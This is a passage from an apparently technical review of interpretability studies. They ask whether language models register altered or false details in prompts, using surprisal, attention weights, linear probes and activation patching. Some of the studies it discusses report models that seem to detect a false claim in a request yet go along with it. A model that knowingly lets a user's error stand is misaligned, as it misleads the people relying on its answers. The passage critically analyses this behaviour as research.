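Ordinary use of a model does not require such a record, because the software does not need the model's predictions for words already in the prompt. When processing later tokens, the model can use both the state that held the prediction and the word that followed. It could in principle compare the two, but surprisal does not show whether it does. In terms of the four senses of "register", high surprisal shows only that the model has an expectation to compare the prompt with, which it would need in order to recognise a deviation.

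### Rare words and unexpected words

A word can have a high surprisal because it is rare in any context. Suppose an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem includes the word "infertile" and names the rabbits' owner Ottoline. The name might have a surprisal of 17 bits and "infertile" 14, although only "infertile" departs from the original problem.

The remedy is to measure the same word in a neutral problem, one with no famous version, and subtract:

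C(w) = S(w | familiar problem) − S(w | neutral problem).

This equals log₂ [p(w | neutral) / p(w | familiar)], so each bit means the word's probability is halved in the familiar problem relative to the neutral one. If "infertile" has a surprisal of 14 bits in Fibonacci's problem and 10 in the neutral one, C is 4 bits, and the word is one-sixteenth as likely in Fibonacci's problem. "Ottoline" might have a surprisal of 17 bits in both, which gives a C of zero.

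The result depends on the choice of neutral problem. In a problem about the cost of feeding rabbits, fertility is off topic, so "infertile" might have a surprisal of 16 bits. C would then be −2, as if Fibonacci's problem had made infertility more likely. The neutral problem should therefore also be about breeding, and averaging over several such problems would make the result depend less on any one of them. Comparisons should stay within one model, because different models give substantially different surprisal estimates (*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, 2026).

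Even a well-measured C cannot show whether a change matters, since replacing "rabbits" with "hares" would also give a positive C.

### Changed phrases and deleted conditions

The unexpected word can differ from the word that carries the new meaning. In the altered ants puzzle, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". If the familiar text is "randomly pick a direction", the first changed word is "the", and "clockwise" may be fairly likely after it. A researcher can sum the surprisals over the whole changed part, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words. The changed part also has to come late enough for the model to have identified the puzzle.

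Deleting a condition may leave no surprising word in the prompt. Suppose someone removes the sentence that gives the rabbits' breeding rate, so the next sentence is the question of how many pairs there will be after a year. A model that has memorized the original wording might assign a high probability to the missing sentence, which would make the first word of the question somewhat surprising. But the question is also a natural continuation, so that word's surprisal may hardly rise. A researcher could instead measure the probability the model assigns to the missing sentence at that point. A high probability would show that the model has memorized the condition, but not that it registers the omission when it processes the question.

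### The Moses question

People also give the familiar answer to altered questions. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark in the Biblical story. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the first experiments, by Erickson and Mattson, who warned people that some questions might be distorted. Their participants still gave the familiar answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions, despite knowing the relevant facts. The rate fell to 26.5% when the experimenters moved the wrong name to the front of the sentence and asked participants to judge it true or false.

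Readers may settle for a "good enough" representation of a sentence without checking every part of it, an explanation that *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* adopts. On this account, they overlook "Moses" because he fits the setting.

"Two" is a template answer to the Moses question, but a good reply points out the mistake, so the question is closer to the false claims inside routine requests than to the infertile rabbits.

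*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a late version of GPT-3 fell for such questions 72% of the time. When a model gave the intuitive answer, the researchers reset it and asked about the underlying fact. For example, one question invited the answer "Antoni Gaudí" but assumed the wrong location for the Sagrada Família, so the follow-up asked where the church is. The smallest models tested mostly gave unrelated answers, because they lacked the knowledge needed to make the mistake or could not follow the question.

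In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on 54 trivia sentences from an earlier study of people. One is a question about which comic strip has Snoopy as a black and white dog, and its two altered versions call him a cat or a mouse. The researchers gave the models an example and told them to answer, or to reply "wrong" if they found an error.

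| Version | ChatGPT replied "wrong" | Vicuna replied "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word (dog) | 0% | 0.2% |
| Closely related error (cat) | 13% | 2.2% |
| Less related error (mouse) | 17% | 1.7% |

ChatGPT did not report more than four-fifths of the errors, even though it had been told to look for them. It reported the less related errors slightly more often, as people do, but the difference was no longer significant once Cai and colleagues removed the examples from the earlier literature. The rates also do not distinguish errors the model overlooked from errors it lacked the knowledge to recognize.

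These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says that "early or smaller" models often answered "two" to the Moses question. The term "semantic illusion" has also broadened. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies it to any error if the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly.

### A matching word lowers surprisal

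The Moses question points to a weakness in using surprisal to detect changed words. People most easily miss wrong words that fit the topic, and such words also tend to have low surprisal.

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, measured this effect on short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" has an apple. "Again" makes sense only if the fruit she ate was an apple. They kept the last sentence fixed and varied what came before it, so differences in the surprisal of "apple" could not come from how rare the word is. This is the closest published design to the corrected measure, although the stories have no famous original.

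| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | The ending | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | coherent | lowest |
| an apple | a pear | coherent | second lowest |
| a pear | an apple | incoherent | second highest |
| a pear | a pear | incoherent | highest |

Six Dutch models and four multilingual ones all showed this order. The incoherent ending is less surprising in the third row than in the fourth because of the apple that Megan did not eat. Takmaz and colleagues call this a coherence illusion. People's eye movements during reading show it too.

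The models' surprisal depended on what Megan did with the apple as well as on repeated words. The second and third stories each mention an apple once before the ending, but the coherent one had lower surprisal. In a parallel set of stories built around "too", however, the Dutch models gave these two cases similar surprisal.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on one Dutch model to tell the four kinds of story apart. It reached 71.88% accuracy on held-out stories, against 25% for guessing, which they interpret as a sign that models track the discourse quite well. A probe that only counted earlier mentions of the apple could do as well. There are two such mentions in the first kind of story, one each in the second and third, and none in the fourth, so the probe would classify the first and fourth correctly every time and the second and third half the time, for 75% overall.

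Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, found a similar effect in grammar. In English, "ever" usually needs a negative word that governs it. The sentence "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear" contains "no", but it does not govern "ever". All four models tested (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3) still gave "ever" a lower surprisal in this sentence than in a version with no negative word.

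The models were less susceptible to two semantic illusions. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" sounds like sensible advice, but it literally means that head injuries should be ignored. Only RoBERTa and GPT-3 had lower surprisal at its last word than at the same word in a plainly implausible sentence. For "More people have been to Russia than I have", which seems to make sense until one tries to say what it means, none of the four models showed the illusion in surprisal. Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that language models are more susceptible to syntactic illusions than to semantic ones. They also caution that a model might not show an illusion because it cannot process the sentence properly, rather than because it processes the literal meaning.

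The study also measured perplexity, which for a sentence of N words is

2^[(S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N],

or 2 raised to the average surprisal. The two measures often disagreed. On the sentences with "ever", every model showed the illusion in surprisal and none in perplexity. The paper leaves the disagreement unexplained, but averaging probably contributes to it. If one word in a sentence of 16 becomes 8 bits less surprising, the average falls by only half a bit, and a small difference elsewhere, such as the one between "no villager" and "the villager", can cancel it.

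An altered puzzle contains many words related to its changed detail. Fibonacci's rabbit problem is about breeding, so "infertile" may be less surprising there than its conflict with the familiar text would suggest. Low surprisal at the changed word is therefore weak evidence that the model processed the prompt as the original puzzle.

### Anomalies, layer by layer

Ordinary surprisal is computed from the output of the last layer. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a score for intermediate layers. It fits a multivariate normal distribution to a model's hidden states at each layer on 1,000 ordinary English sentences. A new token's score is the negative logarithm of its hidden state's density under that distribution, so it is high when the hidden state lies far from the usual ones. Despite its name, this "layerwise surprisal" measures the state after the model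 has read the word, so it could in principle reveal a mismatch that the model recorded.

Li, Zhu and colleagues compared normal sentences with three kinds of anomaly, mostly by changing a single word. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer model from 2019, the scores rose at different depths:

| Anomaly | Example | Where the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The cats won't eating the food | Layers 3–4 |
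| Semantic | The cats won't bake the food | Layer 9 and above |
| Commonsense | Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime | No layer |

One exception was that sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", which the researchers class as semantic anomalies, raised the score in early layers. In two other models, BERT and XLNet, only grammatical anomalies raised it. In all three models, scores in the lowest layers mostly reflected how rare the word was, which also confounds raw surprisal.

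The phrase "an infertile pair of rabbits" is grammatical and meaningful, and it describes something possible, so of the three kinds of anomaly it most resembles the commonsense ones. A general detector of this type would probably miss it.

That does not mean the information is missing from the model. On the sentences about prosecutors, the layerwise score picked out the odd version 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, whereas RoBERTa's word probabilities favoured the normal word 93.9% of the time. The word probabilities did no better than chance on another commonsense set, in which a hamster lifts a backpack, but there the normal sentence was not very likely either.

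The layerwise score is also insensitive to small, specific changes. Each hidden state here has 768 numbers. If the states follow the fitted distribution, their squared distance from the centre has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of about 39. If a mismatch shifted the state by three standard deviations along one direction, the squared distance would rise by only 9 on average. That is hard to detect against the normal variation, although comparing matched sentences removes some of that variation. A linear probe along the same direction would separate states with and without the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.98.

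RoBERTa also processes text in both directions, so its state at a changed word can reflect later text. This is impossible in the chat models that give template answers.

### Perplexity on false claims

The strongest claim based on these measures comes from *Knowing but Not Correcting*. The researchers took the 134 requests that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when bare but had gone along with once they contained the routine additions. They measured three things on the tokens of the original request, once in each setting:

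- *Perplexity*, from the average surprisal of those tokens.
- *Entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, whichever word actually follows.
- *Cosine similarity* between the hidden states in the two settings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Across the 134 requests, the correlation between the two settings was 0.96 for perplexity and 0.90 for entropy. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 at every layer. The paper concludes that the model is equally "surprised" by the false content in both settings, and so registers the error even when it does not correct it.

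A simpler explanation for the correlations is that the same words are about equally predictable in both settings. Some requests contain obscure names and others contain common phrases, and those differences would persist whether or not the claims were false. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test true claims as well, such as the Tesla request with the correct year, 2012, in place of 2008. The paper reports no such control. If true requests also correlated at about 0.96, the correlation would not be evidence that models register errors.

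A correlation does not show that the levels are equal either. If the additions had halved the perplexity of every request, the correlation would still be perfect. Showing that surprise did not fall would require the average difference between the settings.

Averaging over the whole request also hides the effect of the false detail. In the Tesla example, only the year is wrong. In a request of 20 tokens, a 4-bit fall in surprisal at one false token would lower the perplexity by about 13%, which is easily lost among the differences between requests. The cosine similarity has the same weakness, because the researchers averaged the hidden states over the request before comparing them. If 19 of the 20 states stayed the same and the one at the false token turned by 90 degrees, the similarity of the averages would still be between 0.95 (if the other states are at right angles to each other) and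 0.997 (if they all point the same way).

The order of the prompt is perhaps the most serious problem. In the paper's printed examples, the user's background comes before the claim, while the format, length limit and instruction to keep to the task come after it. Qwen3.5-9B processes text from left to right, so text after the claim cannot change the surprisal, entropy or hidden states measured on it. Yet length limits and instructions to keep to the task were among the additions that suppressed corrections most in the study's tests of other models. With those additions placed after the claim, the measured values would match even if the model had detected nothing.

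The measurements do count against the explanation that earlier text made the false claim seem more plausible, for example by suggesting that the user is an expert. The close match gives no sign of a large effect of that kind. The measurements leave open whether the model registered the error in either setting, but its corrections of the bare requests show that it had detected the errors there by the time it answered.

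A better use of surprisal would compare the true and false years at the same point in the prompt:

G = S(2008) − S(2012).

A positive G means that, before reading the date, the model gave 2012 a higher probability than the false year. If G stayed positive after the user's background was added, the model's predictions would still reflect its knowledge of the date. But G only measures what the model expected, so the researchers would have to look at what happens after the false year to find out whether the model detected the error.

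### Surprisal after the change

The words that follow a change can show whether it affected the model's later predictions. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) measures this in text the model is writing. Whenever the model produces "the", the software replaces it with an odd word and lets the model continue. The researchers track surprisal and entropy over a window of eight tokens, leaving out the inserted word because the model did not choose it. They interpret a sustained rise as a sign that the substitution disturbed the model's predictions, even if the visible reply shows no reaction.

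The same measurement could be used on altered puzzles, although nobody appears to have published it for famous ones. A researcher could compare the surprisal of the unchanged words after "permanently infertile" with the surprisal of the same words in the original problem. If a later sentence asks how many pairs there will be after a year, that question should have higher surprisal for a model that has taken the infertility into account. The version with hares provides a control, because an odd word may disturb the next few predictions whatever it means, but hares don't make a question about breeding less expected.

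At the end of the prompt, the researcher can subtract the surprisal of the growth series from that of the constant population. The difference is the model's log-odds in favour of the template answer. Li and colleagues measured the same quantity, using natural logarithms, for walking and driving to the car wash. If the change to infertility lowers the log-odds and the change to hares does not, the altered detail has influenced the model's preference, even if the growth series is still the more probable answer.

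## Attention to the changed detail

Surprisal depends on what the model predicted before it read the changed detail. Attention weights describe the processing that follows, including how much the last prompt token attends directly to "infertile".

### What the weight measures

In each attention head, a token computes a score s for every token up to and including itself, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

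a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

Each token j also has a vector v_j, and the head outputs the weighted sum Σ_j a_j v_j. The weight a_j scales token j's contribution, whose content comes from v_j.

The usual measure adds up the weights from the last prompt token to the tokens of the detail and averages the total over the heads in a layer. A longer prompt leaves less attention for each token, so *Knowing but Not Correcting* also adjusts for length. If the detail has n tokens and the whole prompt has T, the adjusted score is

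R = (T / n) × (average share of attention on the detail).

R is 1 if the detail receives as much attention as it would under an even spread, but real attention is far from even. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) found that in models that take both images and text, "sink" tokens, which receive high attention whatever the question, dominated the attention maps. If sinks receive half the attention, ordinary words score about 0.5 on average, so a score below 1 does not by itself mean that the model gave the detail unusually little attention.

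### How an average can hide one head

Suppose an altered rabbit problem has 50 tokens, two of which are "permanently infertile". An attention head that spread its attention evenly across the problem would put 4% on those two tokens.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share on "permanently infertile" | 60% in one head, 0% in fifteen | 4% in every head |
| Average share | 3.75% | 4% |
| R | 0.94 | 1.00 |

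Layer B attends to the infertility slightly more on average. But layer A has a head that takes most of its input from those two words, while no head in layer B focuses on them.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found heads in small Pythia models that consistently direct attention from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". The deciding word came immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would have seemed to make the same link. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token. In a study of factual errors, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) trained a probe on attention patterns, and the probe selected only about 0.5% of the heads. The selected positions rarely matched across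 model families, so a head found in one model is a poor guide to where to look in another.

### Less attention early, more attention late

*Knowing but Not Correcting* measured R on the same 134 requests as its perplexity comparison. Qwen3.5-9B corrected these requests only in their bare version. R in the fuller version was about 0.6 times its value in the bare version in layers 3 to 11, and 2 to 2.3 times in layers 19 to 27.

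The researchers also plotted the last token's hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most, which together accounted for 54% of the variation. States from the two versions overlapped in layers 3 to 7, were furthest apart in layers 11 to 23, and moved slightly closer in the last layers. From both results, the researchers conclude that the additions divert attention from the false claim while the model is settling on a response, and that attention returns to the claim only after the model has committed to going along with it.

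This account depends on the separation in the middle layers reflecting a decision to comply. But every compliant state came from a fuller prompt, with instructions about format and length, and every correcting state came from a bare one. Those instructions alone could explain the separation.

"Too late" also applies only to the first word of the answer, because the measurements come from a single pass over the prompt, before the model writes anything. As the model writes, each new token passes through all the layers and can attend to the claim again, including in the early layers. A model that begins by describing the 2008 launch of Tesla's Model S could still correct the date in its second sentence.

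### Length, distance and the task itself

A longer prompt could produce part of this pattern without any change in how the model treats the error. The bare Tesla request has 15 words and the fuller version has 40. Counting one token per word, plus about a dozen that mark the start and end of the user's message, the prompts have 27 and 52 tokens. If the last token gave half its attention to the request in both versions, R would be

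(27 / 15) × 0.5 = 0.90 in the bare version, and

(52 / 15) × 0.5 = 1.73 in the fuller one.

The score would almost double even though the request received the same share of attention. If these lengths are typical, most of the late rise comes from the adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, late attention to the request would be only about 4% to 19% higher in the fuller version.

The early fall is different because dilution alone does not explain it. Without the adjustment, early attention would be about 0.3 times its level in the bare version. Spreading attention evenly over the longer prompt would reduce it only to about 0.5 times that level. The adjustment removes this part of the fall, which leaves the reported 0.6. Distance might explain the rest. In the bare prompt, the request comes just before the closing markers, but in the fuller Tesla prompt, 16 words of instructions separate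 them. Heads that favour nearby tokens would give the request less attention for that reason alone. *The Truth Stays in the Family* describes a class of heads whose attention depends mostly on position and only weakly on the question, and associates them with early processing.

Like the perplexity comparison, this measure covers the whole request, not just the false year. A model that is about to describe the Model S has to attend to the request, so we would expect high late attention to it whether or not the model has registered the wrong date. Requests with true claims would be a useful control here too.

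The measurement is also limited to eight of the model's 32 layers, those in which a token can attend to the entire prompt. The paper describes the other 24 as using attention over a limited window, but elsewhere mentions recurrent layers, which pass information from token to token. Either kind of layer could bring information about the claim closer to the last token without affecting these scores.

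A better comparison would use only fuller prompts and compare the model's attention when it corrects the claim with its attention when it complies. The benchmark has suitable cases, since Qwen3.5-9B never fully went along with 157 of the 291 claims it had corrected in the bare requests. Researchers could also move the format instructions in front of the claim, which would bring the claim closer to the answer without changing the prompt's length.

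### More attention on wrong answers

Nguyen and Salim made a similar comparison for a different failure. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), they asked ten open-weight models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. Models often answered no because they checked whether X was true. On false claims, models were right in 25.1% of the responses where they checked the facts in their written reasoning, compared with 75.8% of the rest.

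For each false claim, the researchers measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that fell on X, adding both occurrences and averaging over every head and layer. The prompts had the same form whether the model answered correctly or not. To adjust for longer claims, which can collect more attention simply because they have more tokens, they fitted

share = b₀ + b₁ × wrong + b₂ × length,

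where "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and length is the number of tokens in the claim. The coefficient b₁ estimates the difference in attention between wrongly and correctly answered questions with claims of equal length.

| Model | Share when right | Share when wrong | Difference at equal length (points) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 2.88 | 292 |
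| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.54 | 85 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 7.1% | 1.51 | 289 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 8.5% | 9.8% | 1.22 | 341 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.69 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.76 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.46 | 103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.32 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.59 | 202 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.03 | 318 |

Attention to the claim was higher on wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was significant in every model except Llama 3.2 3B, both before and after the adjustment. The differences look small because they are averages over every head. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so a difference of 0.59 percentage points equals the entire attention of about six heads, which is more than one specialised head could produce.

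The adjustment accounts for the length of the claims but not their other features. Some false claims may be more famous or contain more striking names, which could both attract the model's attention and make it more likely to check them.

This result seems to contradict the early-layer finding from Qwen3.5-9B, where attention was lower when the model failed, because the two studies count opposite behaviours as failure. The model fails on the Tesla request when it doesn't check the claim, and on the belief question when it does. In both studies, more attention to the claim goes with checking, though in the first this holds in the early layers and reverses in the late ones. Nguyen and Salim average over all layers, so it is impossible to tell from their result whether the same reversal occurs.

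They also tested whether the attention affected the answer. While the model wrote, they subtracted a constant from the attention scores from answer tokens to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B the constant was 2, which multiplies the exponential of each score by 0.14, so a head that gave the claim 20% of its attention would then give it about 3%. Accuracy on belief questions with false claims rose from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the claim was true, accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not simply become more inclined to say yes.

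The other nine models gained about one point at most, and Llama 3.2 3B got slightly worse. The claim may still have mattered in those models, because the intervention did not change the last prompt token's attention, which the researchers had measured, and other prompt tokens could still pass on information from the claim.

### Similar weights, different outcomes

An ignored instruction is closer to an altered puzzle, because in both a strong familiar answer competes with a condition in the prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete 2,500 prompts without using the most natural word, for example to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". In 89.6% of the cases where the model used the forbidden word anyway, it had attended more to that word in the instruction than to "Do not". The same was true in 92.6% of the successes, so this pattern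 does not explain the failures. An earlier version of the paper did not measure the rate among successes.

Among prompts where the forbidden word was most likely without the instruction, the mention of that word received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. "Do not" received 0.6% in both. In the last layer, however, the output of the attention heads lowered the forbidden word's score by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Averaging could have obscured a difference in one head, as in the rabbit example. Equal weights can also have different effects, because the vectors they multiply may differ. The feed-forward network in the same layer raised the word's score by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, a larger difference that attention weights don't measure.

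Other studies of instructions and context disagree about the direction:

- Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, added constraints that a model's own correct solution already satisfied. Models sometimes then failed the task, and attended more to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded.
- Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that models followed instructions less reliably after step-by-step reasoning, and attended less to the constraints while writing the answer.
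- *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), which tests what models take sentences to presuppose, reports less attention to the context for one type of modified sentence. Accuracy there was 47% in LLaMA and below 15% in three other models.

The second result has another possible explanation. A model that reasons before answering can attend to its own reasoning as well as the prompt, and that reasoning may restate the constraint. Lower attention to the original words could mean that the model is using the restatement instead.

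### The false-premise heads of 2024

In an earlier study, *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for individual attention heads instead of averages in two Llama-2 chat models, which are now several generations old. They wrote questions with one false detail, such as why Albert Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics (he received the 1921 prize). They kept only facts that the model could state when asked directly.

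To find the heads responsible, they ran each question normally and again with the false detail replaced by a placeholder such as "XX". They then reran the original question with one head's output taken from the placeholder run and all the other heads held at their normal values. They measured that head's influence by the change in the model's score for the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a few heads had far more influence than the rest, and most of these were in the first 16 of its 32 layers. The paper shows the attention patterns of two of them, in the second and sixth layers. Both attended mainly to nearby tokens and hardly connected the false detail with the rest of the question.

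Yuan and colleagues then set the output of these "false premise heads" to zero at the tokens of the false detail. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the true detail.

| Model and questions | Heads constrained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| 7B, prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| 13B, films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| 13B, prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |

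Constraining attention heads identified from prize questions raised the 7B model's accuracy on film questions to about 77%, while constraining randomly chosen heads left it at 46.2%. The effect was therefore not specific to one set of facts.

These heads appear to carry the false detail into later processing. Zeroing them may help because the model then answers more as if the detail were missing, which it could do without noticing a conflict. In an altered puzzle the prompt is right, so zeroing the heads would be the wrong remedy. Blocking the heads that carry "infertile" would probably make the model more likely to answer with the growth series.

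### Low weights and high weights

The model may register "infertile" even when the last token gives the word a low attention weight. In an early layer, the word "rabbits" can attend to "infertile" before it and incorporate its meaning. The last token can then get that information by attending to "rabbits" in a later layer, with almost no direct attention to "infertile". *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) illustrates the first step in Qwen3-8B, where many later tokens in a logic problem attend to the word "round", which spreads its information to all of them.

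A high attention weight does not prove understanding either. The reasoning model that was told its puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi dismissed the statement as a typo, but it presumably had to draw on the statement to do so. A model could likewise attend strongly to "permanently infertile" while writing that the infertility is temporary.

Attention can still help to identify which heads to test. A researcher could write fertile and infertile versions of Fibonacci's problem with the same number of tokens and the changed word in the same position, which would remove the differences in length and distance. The researcher would then record each head's attention separately for these versions and the one with hares. A head that gives extra weight to "infertile" but not to "hares" would be a candidate for carrying the change that matters, although it might only be responding to words about fertility.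 Testing the same word in an unfamiliar breeding problem would help to distinguish these two possibilities, and replacing the head's output would show whether the answer depends on it.

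## Interventions that test whether the signal matters

A signal that a probe or an attention map can reveal may still play no part in the answer. Suppose a hidden state held only two numbers. The first, x, is 1 if the rabbits are infertile and 0 if they can breed. The second, y, is 1 if the text resembles Fibonacci's problem. Suppose also that the later layers give the growth series a log-odds score, relative to a constant population, of

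score = 6y.

If the score ignores x, a probe could still read x perfectly, but changing x would not affect the answer. If the score were 6y − 2x, the infertility would lower it from 6 to 4, and the growth series would still determine the answer. Both models give the same wrong answer and the same probe accuracy, so a researcher has to change x and measure the score to tell them apart.

Patching and steering make such changes, and their results can support three different conclusions:

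- *The signal contributed to the answer.* Removing it from an ordinary run changes the answer, or at least the log-odds.
- *The signal can be made to affect the answer.* Adding or strengthening it changes the answer, although the model may not rely on it otherwise.
- *The intervention made the model more cautious.* The model objects, declines or picks the safer option more often, even when nothing is wrong.

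### One patching run, step by step

Li and colleagues patched the same two models that they had probed, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. For the car-wash question, a run goes as follows:

1. The researchers run a *donor* prompt. This is the Explicit version, which states that the car has to be at the car wash. They save the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer.
2. They run a *recipient* prompt, the Active version, which lacks that statement. They record the gap g = log p(correct answer) − log p(tempting answer), here driving minus walking.
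3. They run the recipient again. At the chosen layer they overwrite the last token's state with the donor's. Every other token keeps its own state.
4. The remaining layers process this mixture, and the researchers record the gap again. The effect of the patch is Δ = g(patched) − g(original).

They then repeated the procedure with the Removed version as the recipient. In each model they patched the layer where the probe had been most accurate, about two thirds of the way through Qwen3-14B and five sixths of the way through GPT-OSS-20B.

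The gap is measured in nats (natural-log units), and an increase of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Li and colleagues decided in advance to count a repair as successful only if it raised the Active gap by more than 1 nat and changed the Removed gap by no more than 1 nat.

| Model | Recipient | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Active | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
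| Qwen3-14B | Removed | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Active | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Removed | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, the patch multiplied the odds of the correct answer on Active prompts by about 590. If we consider only the two answers, the average gaps between them correspond to a rise in the correct answer's probability from 80% to 99.96%.

Li and colleagues describe this as repairing failed prompts, but they averaged over all 100 scenarios, and Qwen3-14B already answered 76.2% of the Active prompts correctly. A prompt that goes from +3 to +9 adds as much to the average as one that goes from −3 to +3, although only in the second does the answer change from wrong to right. Counting the wrong answers that the patch corrected would be more informative.

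The change on Removed prompts is within the limit, but it still cuts the odds of the correct answer by more than half, equivalent to a fall in probability from 84% to 69%.

### A constraint or a finished decision

The model predicts the next word from the last token's final state, so a patch at the last layer would give the recipient the donor's next-word probabilities, whatever the donor's state represented. Qwen3-14B answers 94.4% of the Explicit prompts correctly, so such a patch would correct most failures without showing how the model handles the constraint. Layer 27 is well before the last layer, but the state there may already make the word "drive" more likely.

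The Removed result is evidence against the explanation that the donor state carries a finished decision to drive. Both recipients receive the same donor state, so such a decision should also push the Removed version towards driving, where walking is correct. The gap would then fall from +1.66 to about −7.8, but it fell only to +0.82. The result also counts against general caution, because the patch added 6.38 nats to the constraint-respecting action on Active prompts and only 0.84 on Removed ones. These two figures assume that a positive gap always favours the correct answer for that version.

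However, the donor state had surprisingly little effect. The remaining dozen or so layers would have to override a strong preference for driving using the recipient's earlier tokens. A simpler possibility is that the two versions call for differently worded answers. If the researchers scored words other than "drive" on the Removed prompts, a preference for "drive" might hardly affect the gap. The paper does not define the correct and tempting answers for Removed prompts.

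A better test would use a donor prompt that leads to the same answer for a different reason. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, the answer is to drive, but only because of the distance. If patching in a state from this prompt raised "drive" in the car-wash question as much as the Explicit donor did, the patch would probably be transferring the decision to drive. If only the Explicit donor had this effect, that would be much stronger evidence that the patch transfers the requirement that the car be at the car wash.

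Li and colleagues mention a donor-shuffling control, which takes the donor from a different scenario, but report no results for it. The control would show whether any state from another scenario can raise the gap, but not whether the original donor's effect comes from the constraint or the decision, because a donor about moving a couch would supply both the wrong constraint and the wrong answer for the car wash.

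### How depth and position affect a patch

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* reports a control of this kind for models that take images. The task was to choose a set of cards that met budget and compatibility rules. The researchers changed one card outside the solution so that it looked attractive but was incompatible with the others. They kept only the pairs where the model solved the original and failed the changed version, so every recipient was a run in which the model had answered wrongly.

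The researchers then replaced the states of all the prompt tokens with those from either the matching original problem or an unrelated problem with a different solution. On 99 four-card pairs, patching the first block (layer) of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with states from the matching original restored a valid answer in 96% of cases, while states from the unrelated problem never did. Success at the first block is nearly guaranteed, because replacing every prompt state that early amounts to giving the model the original problem. The result at block 24, where states from the matching original still restored a valid answer in 88% of cases, is more informative.

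Patching at block 27 restored only 3%, probably because the answer tokens had already drawn the relevant information from the prompt. A researcher who had patched that block alone might have concluded that the prompt's hidden states did not matter. The depth at which patching stopped working varied between models. In Gemma-3-4B, the matching donor's advantage disappeared about 60% of the way through the model, while in InternVL3-8B it was still clear at 85%.

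The effect also depended on which tokens were replaced. At block 24 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replacing only the image tokens gave the matching donor an advantage of 37 percentage points, and replacing only the other tokens gave 36. Replacing both gave 88, more than their sum. When a patch covers only some of the positions, the model can still use the old information at the others.

### What the failed patch leaves open

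Li and colleagues interpret the change of −0.07 in GPT-OSS-20B as a sign that the model represents the constraint but does not use it in the decision. Their behavioural results make this doubtful, because GPT-OSS-20B answered 76.5% of the Active prompts correctly and 94.1% of the Explicit ones. Stating the constraint therefore changes the model's answers, by some route that the patch missed.

The patch may also have come too early in the response. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it may not have begun to choose between the two answers at the last prompt token. All its gaps were close to zero, which fits this explanation. A patch so near the end of the network should bring the recipient's gap close to the donor's. If the recipient's gap hardly moved, the Explicit prompt had probably produced a small gap at that token as well. Knowing the donor's gap would help settle the question, but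 Li and colleagues do not report it. They acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed where patching one failed.

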